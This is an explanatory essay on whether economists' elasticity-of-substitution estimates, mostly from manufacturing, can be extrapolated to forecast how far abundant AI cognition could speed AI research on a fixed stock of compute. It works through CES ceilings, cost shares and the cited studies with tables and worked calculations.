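# Extrapolating substitution elasticities to input ratios far beyond historical experience

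## What the elasticity of substitution measures, and how far the estimates are extrapolated

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input to production can replace another, as when a factory buys machines and hires fewer workers. Forecasts of how far AI could speed up AI research now rely on it. This research has two main inputs, thinking and experiments. AI systems may soon supply enormous amounts of thinking, while the computing power for experiments grows much more slowly. The speed of research would then depend on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

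Most estimates of σ come from factories and national economies, where the mix of inputs has changed little. Forecasters apply them to a world with a thousand or a million times more thinking per experiment. This extrapolation matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving its own software, with no added hardware. A fixed stock of chips could stop the acceleration early if thinking substitutes poorly for experiments, but may hardly matter until late if it substitutes well.

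### More thinking, the same experiments

Suppose an AI lab with 1,000 researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running trials hires another 1,000 researchers of equal skill. Research should speed up, because the newcomers can design trials more carefully, catch bugs before a run wastes a week, and learn more from old results. It probably won't go twice as fast, because twice as many people now share the same chips. The interesting case is a much larger increase in researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how much AI progress would accelerate with a million AIs working on it, each better than the best human researchers.

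Cognition is the thinking that people or AI systems contribute to research, measured in researcher-equivalents. The other input is experiments, which in AI research consist mostly of the computing power for trials. The input ratio is cognition divided by experiments, scaled so that today's mix equals 1. The lab that doubled its staff has therefore moved to a ratio of 2.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define the elasticity of substitution, σ, using a buyer who spends a fixed budget to get as much output as possible. If the price of cognition falls by 1% relative to the price of experiments, the buyer raises the ratio of cognition to experiments by σ percent. When σ is 0.7, for example, the ratio rises by 0.7%.

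The definition also works with marginal products instead of prices. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, and a buyer who minimizes costs keeps relative marginal products in line with relative prices. So if the ratio of cognition to experiments rises by 1%, the marginal product of cognition relative to that of experiments falls by (1/σ)%, or about 1.4% at σ = 0.7. Forecasters need this version because they start from a large increase in cognition and want to know how much each extra unit still adds to output.

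When σ is below 1, the value of each unit of cognition falls faster than the quantity rises, so cognition takes a shrinking share of the budget as it becomes plentiful. Economists call such inputs complements (strictly, "gross" complements). Trammell and Korinek's example is food, which took a larger share of people's spending when it was scarce. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with σ = 0, because extra left shoes are worth nothing. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the plentiful one takes a growing share of the budget, as factory goods did when they displaced handmade ones. When σ is exactly 1, the fall in value cancels the rise in quantity, and each input's share of cost never changes. A production function with this property is called Cobb–Douglas.

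Writers on AI often quote a different parameter, ρ (rho), which carries the same information:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

So σ = 0.7 is about ρ = −0.43, and σ = 1 is ρ = 0. Complements have negative ρ.

### The constant-elasticity function and its ceiling

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The standard choice in this debate is the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced to economics in 1961. It has the same σ at every input ratio. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fit two versions of it to data from four AI labs, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses it to work out how fast progress could go on a fixed stock of chips. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies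 the transition to advanced AI.)

The function is easiest to handle in normalised units, in which both inputs and the output equal 1 today. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, recommend this because it separates the job of each parameter from the others; in raw units, the weights on the inputs change their meaning whenever σ changes. Write C for cognition, E for experiments and Y for the pace of AI software progress, each relative to today:

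Y = [s₀C^ρ + (1 − s₀)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s₀ is cognition's share today, which is the percentage by which research output rises when cognition increases by 1%. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = C^s₀ × E^(1 − s₀).

Now hold experiments at today's level, E = 1, and let cognition grow without limit. If σ is below 1 then ρ is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The cognition term disappears, leaving

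ceiling = (1 − s₀)^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is the largest speed-up that unlimited cognition could give with experiments held fixed. With equal starting shares it is 0.5 raised to the power 1/ρ, which is about 5 for σ = 0.7. Under this function, adding AI researchers could therefore never make research more than about five times as fast as today. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas and there is no ceiling. With equal shares, the pace of research then grows as the square root of cognition. Published estimates of ρ give ceilings from 2 to about 100.

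The ceiling also depends on the starting share, which gets much less attention than σ. A lab's accounts can be used to estimate the share. Suppose a lab spends a third of its research budget on cognition, and has shifted money between the inputs until an extra dollar buys the same progress whichever input it goes to. Then 1% more cognition costs a third of 1% of the budget and yields about a third of 1% more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prove more generally that if labs minimise costs and returns to scale are constant (doubling both inputs doubles output), an input's share of cost equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it. Where labs allocate money badly, the shares reflect only what the labs believe about the inputs' marginal products.

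Values for s₀ vary widely. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI labs spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute, with a central value of two-thirds, which leaves one-third for cognition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which assumes a Cobb–Douglas function for research and development in general, sets cognition's share at 0.7 because labour takes about 70% of R&D spending in US data. Forethought assumes equal weights. With σ at 0.7, these three starting shares give ceilings of about 2.6, 17 and 5 respectively, so a ceiling means little without its starting share. For AI labs, a share of one-third looks better founded than a figure for R&D across the whole economy.

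The ceiling limits the speed of research, so research at five times today's pace would still accumulate results every year. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that a CES function is static, meaning it relates the inputs of one period to the output of the same period. Whether progress accelerates over time depends on feedback from one period to the next, as well as on σ.

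### What a forecast needs when σ may change

Nothing so far shows that σ is the same at every input ratio, but the gain from extra cognition can be calculated in two steps without assuming that it is.

Start with cognition's share, now written s because it may move. At any input ratio, s is the percentage gain in research from 1% more cognition. Its odds, s/(1 − s), equal the lab's spending on cognition divided by its spending on experiments, which is the relative marginal product of cognition multiplied by the input ratio. Raise the ratio by 1%. The relative marginal product falls by (1/σ)%, so the odds change by

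(1 − 1/σ)%

For each 1% rise in the ratio, the odds fall by 0.43% at σ = 0.7, do not change at σ = 1, and rise by 0.5% at σ = 2. The expression 1 − 1/σ is ρ, except that here σ may vary with the ratio.

The second step adds up the gains. With experiments fixed, the first 1% of extra cognition brings s% more research, the next 1% brings a slightly different s%, and so on to the end. In symbols, for a final input ratio R,

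ln Y = ∫ s d(ln r), from r = 1 to r = R

If you plot s against the logarithm of the input ratio, the area under the curve is the logarithm of the total speed-up. Growiec and Muck build production functions for capital and labour in the same way. They start with σ at each ratio, integrate once to get relative marginal products, and integrate again to get output. The CES function is the special case in which σ is constant.

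When σ = 0.7, each doubling of the input ratio multiplies the ratio of cognition's share to the remaining share by 0.74. If cognition's share starts at 50%, it falls to 43% after one doubling, about 5% after ten and under 0.3% after twenty. The first doubling speeds research up by 38%, the tenth by about 4% and the twentieth by about 0.2%. Research speed has a ceiling because these gains shrink almost geometrically, so their total stays finite however many doublings there are.

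An estimate of σ made near today's input ratio is a local elasticity, which means it applies only at the beginning of this path. A forecast requires the value at every ratio along the way, and using the CES function means assuming that these values all equal the first. Trammell and Korinek, who use the function through most of their review, acknowledge that the true value may vary. It could be high when labour is more abundant than capital and low otherwise, or the other way round. They treat constancy as a helpful starting point for exploring preliminary hypotheses. The usual assumptions about production don't imply that σ is constant either. Economists normally assume that more of an input yields more output, at a diminishing rate, and Growiec and Muck point out that σ can still rise or fall as the ratio changes under those assumptions.

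The predicted speed-up in research depends heavily on the values of σ outside the range with data. Suppose the two inputs start with equal shares and the data cover only the first doubling of the input ratio. If σ is 0.7 over that doubling and 1 at every higher ratio, cognition's share falls to 43% and stays there, each later doubling adds about 34%, and a millionfold rise in the ratio speeds research up about 370 times. The CES function with σ = 0.7 throughout is identical over the first doubling but gives a speed-up of only 5 times. If σ is instead 1 over the first doubling and 0.7 afterwards, the same millionfold rise speeds research up about 7 times, whereas the Cobb–Douglas function, which is also identical over the first doubling, gives 1,000 times.

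These are toy functions, and nobody proposes a σ that jumps at a ratio of exactly 2. Functions in which σ changes smoothly can behave in much the same way.

### From one doubling to twenty

Forethought reports that estimates of ρ often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and calls extrapolating from them "truly heroic". Because gains add up along a logarithmic scale, doublings are the natural unit of distance. A twofold change is one doubling, a thousandfold change is about ten, and a millionfold change is about twenty, so the data cover about a twentieth of the distance to a millionfold change.

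The table gives the speed-up in research for three constant values of σ, with equal starting shares and experiments held fixed.

| Input ratio | Doublings | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 17 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 5.0 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | – | 5.0 | 512 | no ceiling |

After one doubling, the three columns differ by less than 3%. No one could tell them apart from the pace of research alone, though cost shares would help, since at σ = 0.7 cognition's share has already fallen from 50% to 43%. After twenty doublings, the columns differ by a factor of 200. So even if σ is constant, a modest error in the local estimate leads to an enormous error in the projection. The possibility that σ changes along the way adds further uncertainty.

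The twofold range describes the economic estimates, but the input ratio in AI research has varied far more. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, while the labour devoted to frontier research has varied by three or perhaps four. If those figures are roughly right, the ratio has changed ten-thousandfold or more. However, compute for experiments became more abundant relative to cognitive labour, while the forecasts concern cognitive labour becoming more abundant relative to compute.

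People consider a ratio of a million partly because software can be copied. If the lab with 1,000 researchers could run a million AI systems, each as good as one of its staff, its input ratio would rise about a thousandfold. If the systems also thought a thousand times faster, and we count speed as equivalent to numbers, the ratio would rise about a millionfold.

Better software could also multiply the cognition available from the same chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates by how much. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so an algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result doubles effective compute. The calculation starts from human learning, which takes around 10^24 operations over a lifetime. It assumes that GPT-6, still a future model in March 2025,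 would take 10^29 operations to train. If each of those operations were about as useful as one in a human brain, the model's training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's learning.

Progress could also continue past the level of the human brain. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of about twelve, or some forty doublings.

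Twelve orders of magnitude is a guess at how much room for improvement remains, from what Forethought presents as a rough research note, and not a forecast that anyone will use it all. The estimate also covers only the compute needed for training. Training a model with less compute doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to run it, so the figure doesn't translate directly into a trillion times more researchers. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that many experiments need, which would hold the input ratio down. Even so, a millionfold ratio requires only half of those twelve orders of magnitude to turn into extra cognition. It is therefore a reasonable case to analyse, and forecasting a software intelligence explosion requires some assumption about what happens at that ratio.

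The input ratio may already have begun to rise. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, and human researchers supplied most of the cognition at first, so the ratio will have risen by far less. The increase can't be calculated from public figures, because the labs don't publish what they spend on inference for research.

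## The case for applying measured elasticities to a world of abundant cognition

No one has measured σ at an input ratio of a thousand or a million, so one camp uses the elasticities that economists have measured elsewhere, mostly for labour and capital, until better evidence is available. Most of those values imply a low limit on research speed, which would end a software intelligence explosion soon after it began.

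### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, makes this argument about AI research. On a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers improve their own algorithms, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Epoch had earlier concluded that this feedback loop was about as likely as not to take off if researcher effort were the only input. But research probably needs data from experiments too. If thinking and experiments are complements, the loop runs only until experiments limit it, and going further then requires making more chips.

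How soon that happens depends on σ, and Epoch knows of no good estimate for AI research. It therefore turns to "other cases where we do have data", using the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Epoch, a value this low would make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch concludes that people should treat such an explosion as unlikely by default, but concedes that the evidence is too weak to rule out a σ of 1 or more.

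Epoch doesn't show the calculation behind the tenfold figure. Forethought tried to reconstruct it by putting the manufacturing estimate into a CES function with equal starting shares. With ρ rounded to −0.4, unlimited cognition could make research about six times as fast as today. Forethought had also heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. In the table below, the ceilings for equal shares are Forethought's, and the other columns are calculated with the same function.

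| ρ | σ | Ceiling, equal starting shares | Ceiling, cognition's share one-third | Input ratio at which research reaches half its ceiling (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 | 6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 | 14,000 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 | 2.5 million |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 | 280 billion |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | – |

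At ρ = −0.4, research reaches half its maximum speed once cognition has grown 17-fold. At ρ = −0.15, that takes a 2.5-million-fold increase, so research could keep speeding up for a long time before it neared the ceiling. Both values lie within the range of economists' estimates, so Epoch's argument depends heavily on its choice of 0.7 for the elasticity.

A ceiling of six limits the pace of research, whereas Epoch's tenfold figure concerns the total improvement before the explosion fizzles. Forethought couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but it could be derived from cognition's share, s. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms supplies 1% more cognition but also slows research by b% because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The pace of research then changes by (s − b)%, so progress accelerates only while s is greater than b. At σ = 0.7, s falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as cognition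 grows tenfold. Unless b is below 0.27, acceleration ends before a tenfold improvement, as Epoch says.

This calculation depends on b as well as σ. If researcher effort were the only input, s would be 1, so Epoch's even odds for that case suggest that b is somewhere near 1. With b that high and cognition's share at one half, progress would never accelerate, even at σ = 1. Forethought is more optimistic and judges the returns to software research to be well above what an explosion would require at σ = 1. Some of the apparent disagreement about substitution is therefore about how quickly ideas get harder to find. The calculation also holds the number of experiments fixed, although better algorithms may let labs run more of them on the same chips.

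### Weak links and saturating intelligence

Other economists have built complementarity into models of the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but σ across tasks is only 0.3. Plenty of one task therefore can't make up for a shortage of another, and the scarcest tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else.

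Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines did some of the tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks make up a share s of total cost, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is another form of the ceiling formula. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.3 infinite software would raise GDP by less than 1%. At the same σ, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75, the same gain in cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

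An elasticity of 0.3 looks too low for an AI lab. If cognition's share is one-third, unlimited cognition would speed up the lab's research by less than a fifth, so no amount of talent could cut the time that research takes by more than about a sixth. Jones and Tonetti don't make this claim about AI labs, but it follows from applying their value to one.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes human judgement as a possible weak link in research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert" and which hypothesis to test. On this view, the large gains won't come until machines do the vast majority of such tasks. If AI systems did all the thinking in a lab, human judgement would no longer be the scarce input, and experiments would be the main candidate for the new weak link.

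Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. In their model, research uses the same output as everything else, so automating production automates research too. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across US private business, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

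Both simulations use σ = 0.3. Growth explodes in the faster one because machines eventually take over the last tasks that depend on people. A low elasticity therefore limits growth only while something essential stays scarce. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed by definition, so chips stay scarce and complementarity may limit growth more than it does in an economy that can build more machines. In the wider economy, growth depends heavily on when automation arrives. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier.

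The value of 0.3 is also a recent choice. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and cited a survey by Gechert and colleagues as an example of work that finds a median near 0.5. The March version cites the same survey for a mean of 0.3. The forecast for 2060 hardly changed from the January draft, which put incomes 19% above trend. The long-run forecast changed a lot. On the main path, growth eventually exploded in the January draft but settled at a high, finite rate in the March version. Other numbers also changed between the drafts, so σ may not account for the whole difference.

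Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. In one simulation, AI capital doubles every six months while physical capital and the labour force stay the same. With σ = 0.6 between the sectors, output approaches a limit:

limit = τ^(1/ρ) × P

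Here P is the output of the physical sector and τ is that sector's weight in the production function. They write, "You cannot build a car with pure intelligence." Wages rise quickly and level off some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence work. In another run, they raise σ to 1.33 and let AI double only every 24 months. Wages then dip during automation but can grow without limit afterwards.

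The level of the limit means little in this model. It falls from about 32 times physical output to about 5 times as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the range Kording and Marinescu try. They picked their central weight of 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. The model does show that even very fast growth in AI can't prevent saturation if the physical sector stands still and σ stays at 0.6.

### Moving a figure from factories to research

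The main reason to use any of these numbers is that complementarity between broad inputs is common. Trammell and Korinek point out that economists have found a substantially negative ρ for labour and capital in various places and periods. Besides the survey by Gechert and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti cite elasticity estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young. If nearly every estimate for labour and capital is below 1, it seems reasonable to expect the same of thinking and experiments until someone gives a reason to treat them differently.

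That reasoning rests on less evidence than the number of citations suggests. Epoch, Kording and Marinescu, Jones and Tonetti, and Trammell and Korinek all cite Oberfield and Raval, so their agreement partly reflects a single study of US manufacturing. Kording and Marinescu say there is "no direct measurement" of the elasticity they need. They use the manufacturing figure because capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles intelligence. Epoch uses it for a different pair of inputs, with computing power in the role of capital. In Kording and Marinescu's model, computing power belongs to the intelligence sector, the abundant one, whereas in an AI lab it would be the scarce input. Saturation in their model therefore isn't evidence that computing power will hold back AI research.

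Whether two inputs are complements also depends on how we divide them up. For different intelligence tasks, Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 2.2, taken from estimates for similar physical goods. Thinking and experiments could also substitute for each other, at least partly, because a researcher who designs trials well may need fewer of them. Forethought notes that AI labs can run smaller trials or stop them early, and sees no clear equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Data from AI labs, such as Whitfill and Wu's, at least concern the right pair of inputs.

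Epoch offers two pieces of evidence from research itself. First, among the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they would also matter at σ = 1, and Epoch accepts that the pattern can't show how complementary the inputs are. Second, Epoch notes that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had automated parts of research by early 2025 without any dramatic acceleration. This is some evidence that research tasks complement one another, but Epoch accepts that it isn't directly about thinking and experiments. It also predates the surge in AI coding at the labs in 2026.

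Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation has a similar weakness. They cite work showing that research productivity falls by 8–10% a year and that information technology never added more than one percentage point to annual growth. These are signs of diminishing returns, but a Cobb–Douglas function also has diminishing returns, and its output has no ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti's figures on computers may be the most relevant evidence, because they cover an enormous change in quantity. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computing power's share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The share should fall if σ is below 1, whereas it should have risen sharply if computing power were a substitute for other inputs.

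The same figures allow a rough estimate of σ. By the definition of σ, a 1% fall in the price of computing changes spending on it, relative to other inputs, by (σ − 1)%. Kording and Marinescu say the price halves roughly every two years, so it would have halved about twelve times since 2000, a 4,000-fold fall. Relative spending fell by only 31%. This implies a σ of about 0.96, far above 0.3. With equal starting shares, that value would put the ceiling in the millions.

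Jones and Tonetti can reconcile the two numbers. Their 0.3 applies when the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed. Over these decades computers took over new tasks, which pushed the share of income going to them back up. For the same reason, Jones and Tonetti treat estimates for labour and capital as an upper bound on the elasticity among tasks. A forecaster who uses 0.3 for AI research has to assume that labs would find no new uses for abundant cognition, even though firms found many for cheap computing.

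### A ceiling without a constant elasticity

Defenders of a ceiling don't have to believe that σ is constant. Suppose σ can vary in any way as cognition becomes abundant, but never exceeds some value m below 1. For each 1% rise in the input ratio, the odds s/(1 − s) then fall by at least (1/m − 1)%. Cognition's share is therefore never higher than in a CES function with σ = m and the same starting share, and the total speed-up can't exceed that function's ceiling:

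ceiling ≤ (1 − s₀)^(−m/(1 − m))

With equal starting shares and m = 0.8, this upper limit is 16. So even if σ varied between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely, research would never go more than 16 times as fast as today. The argument assumes only an upper limit on σ, so it isn't defeated by the objection, which Forethought emphasizes, that nobody has tested the CES function over such a range.

The gap between σ and 1 can't shrink to nothing, however. Suppose σ starts at 0.5 and climbs towards 1 in such a way that the speed-up at an input ratio of R is

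Y = 1 + ½ ln R

This function has no ceiling, although σ is below 1 at every ratio. But a millionfold increase in cognition makes research only about eight times as fast. The same increase makes research 88 times as fast with a constant σ of 0.9, even though that function has a ceiling. The speed-up at a particular ratio matters more for a forecast than whether a ceiling exists.

The claim that σ stays below 1 is also an extrapolation, though a more modest one than the claim that σ is constant. In the earlier example, σ rose permanently from 0.7 to 1 after one doubling of the input ratio, and a millionfold increase in cognition sped up research about 370 times. If the rise comes after five doublings, the speed-up is about 21 times. If it comes after ten, the speed-up is about 6 times, barely more than if σ had stayed at 0.7. By then cognition's share has fallen to 5%, and only a σ well above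 1 would restore it. Even if σ jumped to 2 after ten doublings, the total speed-up would be only about 27 times.

A low ceiling requires σ to be clearly below 1 only for roughly the first ten doublings of the input ratio, not up to a ratio of a million or to infinity. If the estimates for labour and capital cover about one doubling, σ over the other nine is a matter of judgement.

### Every forecast needs some function

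Someone who rejects the measured elasticities but still forecasts research speed must assume something else about cognition's share. Any forecast for a millionfold input ratio, even a guess made without reference to σ, implies an average share along the way equal to ln Y / ln R, where Y is the speed-up and R is the input ratio. Expecting research to go a thousand times as fast implies an average share of 50%, expecting thirtyfold implies about 25%, and expecting fivefold implies about 12%.

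The critics' alternatives also rest on judgement. An earlier Forethought report on the software intelligence explosion assumed σ = 1, which Forethought later called probably a bit too high. It now thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausible given its conversations with AI researchers. That range may be right, but Forethought chose it largely for the results it implies. A borrowed elasticity at least comes from data that others can check. Kording and Marinescu hope that models like theirs will turn disagreements about outcomes into disagreements about measurable parameters.

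This is a good reason to write the function down, but it doesn't favour a constant σ of 0.7 over the other possibilities. Oberfield and Raval measured their figure for factories, and however carefully they did so, it is still a guess that AI research resembles a factory. Forecasters who report only the result for a constant 0.7 treat that guess as established, but they could report results for several functions side by side.

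## The case that the estimates say almost nothing about takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress may speed up sharply. Critics of forecasting it with elasticities (σ) estimated from factories and national economies could be making the strong claim that these estimates carry no information about takeoff, so a forecaster should reach the same forecast without them. Or they could be making the weak claim that the estimates carry a little information, enough for a starting guess that better evidence can easily overturn.

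Forethought makes the weak claim, treating the economists' calculation as a weak prior, a starting belief that deserves little weight against more direct evidence. It gives seven groups of reasons, ordered roughly from least to most important. The "truly heroic" extrapolation from twofold variation is third, so four groups rank above it in importance.

Ho and Whitfill have similar doubts about Charles Jones's model, the standard account of how research effort turns into new ideas. Economists built it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years, and Ho and Whitfill wouldn't be surprised if the model were badly wrong there. They still estimate its parameters and think the results, taken at face value, make an explosion look plausible,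 so they doubt the estimates without dismissing them.

The economist Peter Pedroni comes closer to the strong claim that the estimates are almost no evidence about takeoff. In the LessWrong post that describes CES functions as static, he is quoted as agreeing "completely that the CES production function is not appropriate", but the post doesn't give his reasons. Rejecting the function is also not the same as rejecting the estimates, because AI research has some σ at today's input ratio, whether or not σ is the same at other ratios.

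A forecaster can also act on the strong claim without stating it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use surveys and their own judgement, not any economist's estimate of σ, to predict how fast research will go at each stage of automation. They still describe mathematical models as very informative and warn only against relying on them too heavily.

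### How precise an estimate would have to be

The extrapolation objection is easiest to see by comparing three CES functions that have equal starting shares and differ only in ρ. The first has roughly the manufacturing value of ρ, the second is Cobb–Douglas, and in the third the inputs are mild substitutes.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from doubling cognition | Cognition's share after doubling | Speed-up from a millionfold rise |
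|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 43% | 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 53% | 42,000 |

After one doubling, the functions again give nearly the same pace of research. The first two differ by 2.4% and the last two by 1.2%. Uncertainty about the starting share can easily hide gaps this small. For example, a Cobb–Douglas function in which cognition starts at 46.5% of costs instead of 50% also gives a speed-up of 1.38. That 3.5-point difference is much smaller than the 16-point range in Ho and Whitfill's guess at the share of research money that labs spend on compute.

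Economists mostly avoid this problem by studying prices and spending, which respond more strongly than output does. If cognition became half as expensive relative to experiments, a cost-minimising lab would raise its input ratio 1.6-fold under the first function, twofold under the second and 2.4-fold under the third. A careful study could therefore distinguish the three functions even with only twofold variation.

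A forecast for a millionfold ratio may need a very precise estimate of σ. Near σ = 1, shifting ρ by 0.03 halves or doubles the predicted speed-up, from 1,000 to about 490 or 2,000. Keeping the speed-up within that range with 95% confidence would require an estimate of σ with a standard error of about 0.015. Whitfill and Wu, who have the only estimates for AI labs, report standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18 for their two main results.

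Errors in estimating σ matter less when σ is lower. As ρ goes from −0.5 to −0.3, the speed-up from a millionfold rise only goes from 4 to 10. If σ were constant and clearly below 1, a rough estimate would be enough. Imprecision is therefore a weak objection to Epoch's argument from manufacturing. A critic would have to argue that AI research differs from manufacturing, or that σ changes as cognition becomes abundant.

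The objection also favours neither side. If nobody has observed σ at high input ratios, it could be lower there as easily as higher. Forethought seems to recognise this, since it concludes from the length of the extrapolation only that we should be very wary. It argues for a higher ρ on other grounds.

### A condition about infinity and an estimate from a sample

A second difficulty is that the theory of explosions and the statistics of σ concern different things. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with the equation

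dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of a lab's algorithms and F is its research effort, which a CES function computes from cognition and research compute. The exponent φ tells us whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant. Better algorithms let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so cognition grows with A. If research compute stays fixed, growth is explosive when

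- φ > 1, if σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1, where γ is compute's weight in the function
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so F eventually stops growing and only A^φ can drive an explosion, which requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. When σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to cognition, and the full λ contributes to an explosion.

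All three conditions are versions of a single one. Let s∞ be the value that cognition's share approaches as cognition grows without limit. It is 0 when σ is below 1, 1 − γ when σ is exactly 1, and 1 when σ is above 1. Leaving borderline cases aside, growth is explosive if

φ + s∞λ > 1

This resembles the earlier rule that progress accelerates only while cognition's share exceeds b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find (b = 1 − φ when λ = 1), but it applies the rule at the end of the path. A regression measures σ near the beginning, and using that estimate at the end requires assuming that σ never changes.

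Even if σ is constant, the condition can mislead. At σ = 0.99, it rules out an explosion unless φ exceeds 1. Yet with equal starting shares the ceiling is about 6 × 10^29, far beyond what the remaining possible software improvements could reach. At σ = 1.01, the easiest of the three conditions applies. No regression could distinguish 0.99 from 1.01, and the two values give nearly the same speed-up over any range that matters.

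If σ varies, research effort can grow enormously even when the mathematical condition for an explosion isn't met. Suppose σ is 2 until cognition has grown a thousandfold and 0.7 from then on. Research effort then has a ceiling, so there is no explosion in the mathematical sense if φ is below 1, but the ceiling is about 900,000 times today's level.

For takeoff, it is more useful to ask how far and how fast progress goes before it slows down. Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings, in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. If cognition grew in proportion, a forecaster would need to know σ over those 17 doublings, rather than at infinity. That is a smaller requirement, but data spanning a twofold range cover only one doubling.

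### Data on more workers, and none on better ones

The economic data also leave out much of what would change in a takeoff. Forethought points out that the data show what happens when there are more workers per unit of capital, but not when workers become smarter or think faster. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so their data on AI labs have the same gap.

Most models of an intelligence explosion share this limitation. In the model that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines, AI labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better software means more AI workers of the same ability. The paper calls this a "labour explosion" and suggests that it is something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive. However, the equation has no separate input for experiments, so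 a lab short of chips could fall below that bound.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses separate parameters for improvements in efficiency and capability. When the technology improves by 1%, AI systems supply η% more research per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The paper leaves experimental compute for later work, so it doesn't address whether a more capable AI system would learn more from the same experiments.

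Extra researchers of ordinary ability compete for the same chips, but a researcher with better judgement may choose trials that are twice as informative, which has the same effect as running twice as many. In a CES function with constant returns to scale, this doubles the ceiling that a fixed supply of chips puts on research output. So even if we knew σ for the number of researchers exactly, we couldn't use it alone to work out a limit on what better researchers could achieve.

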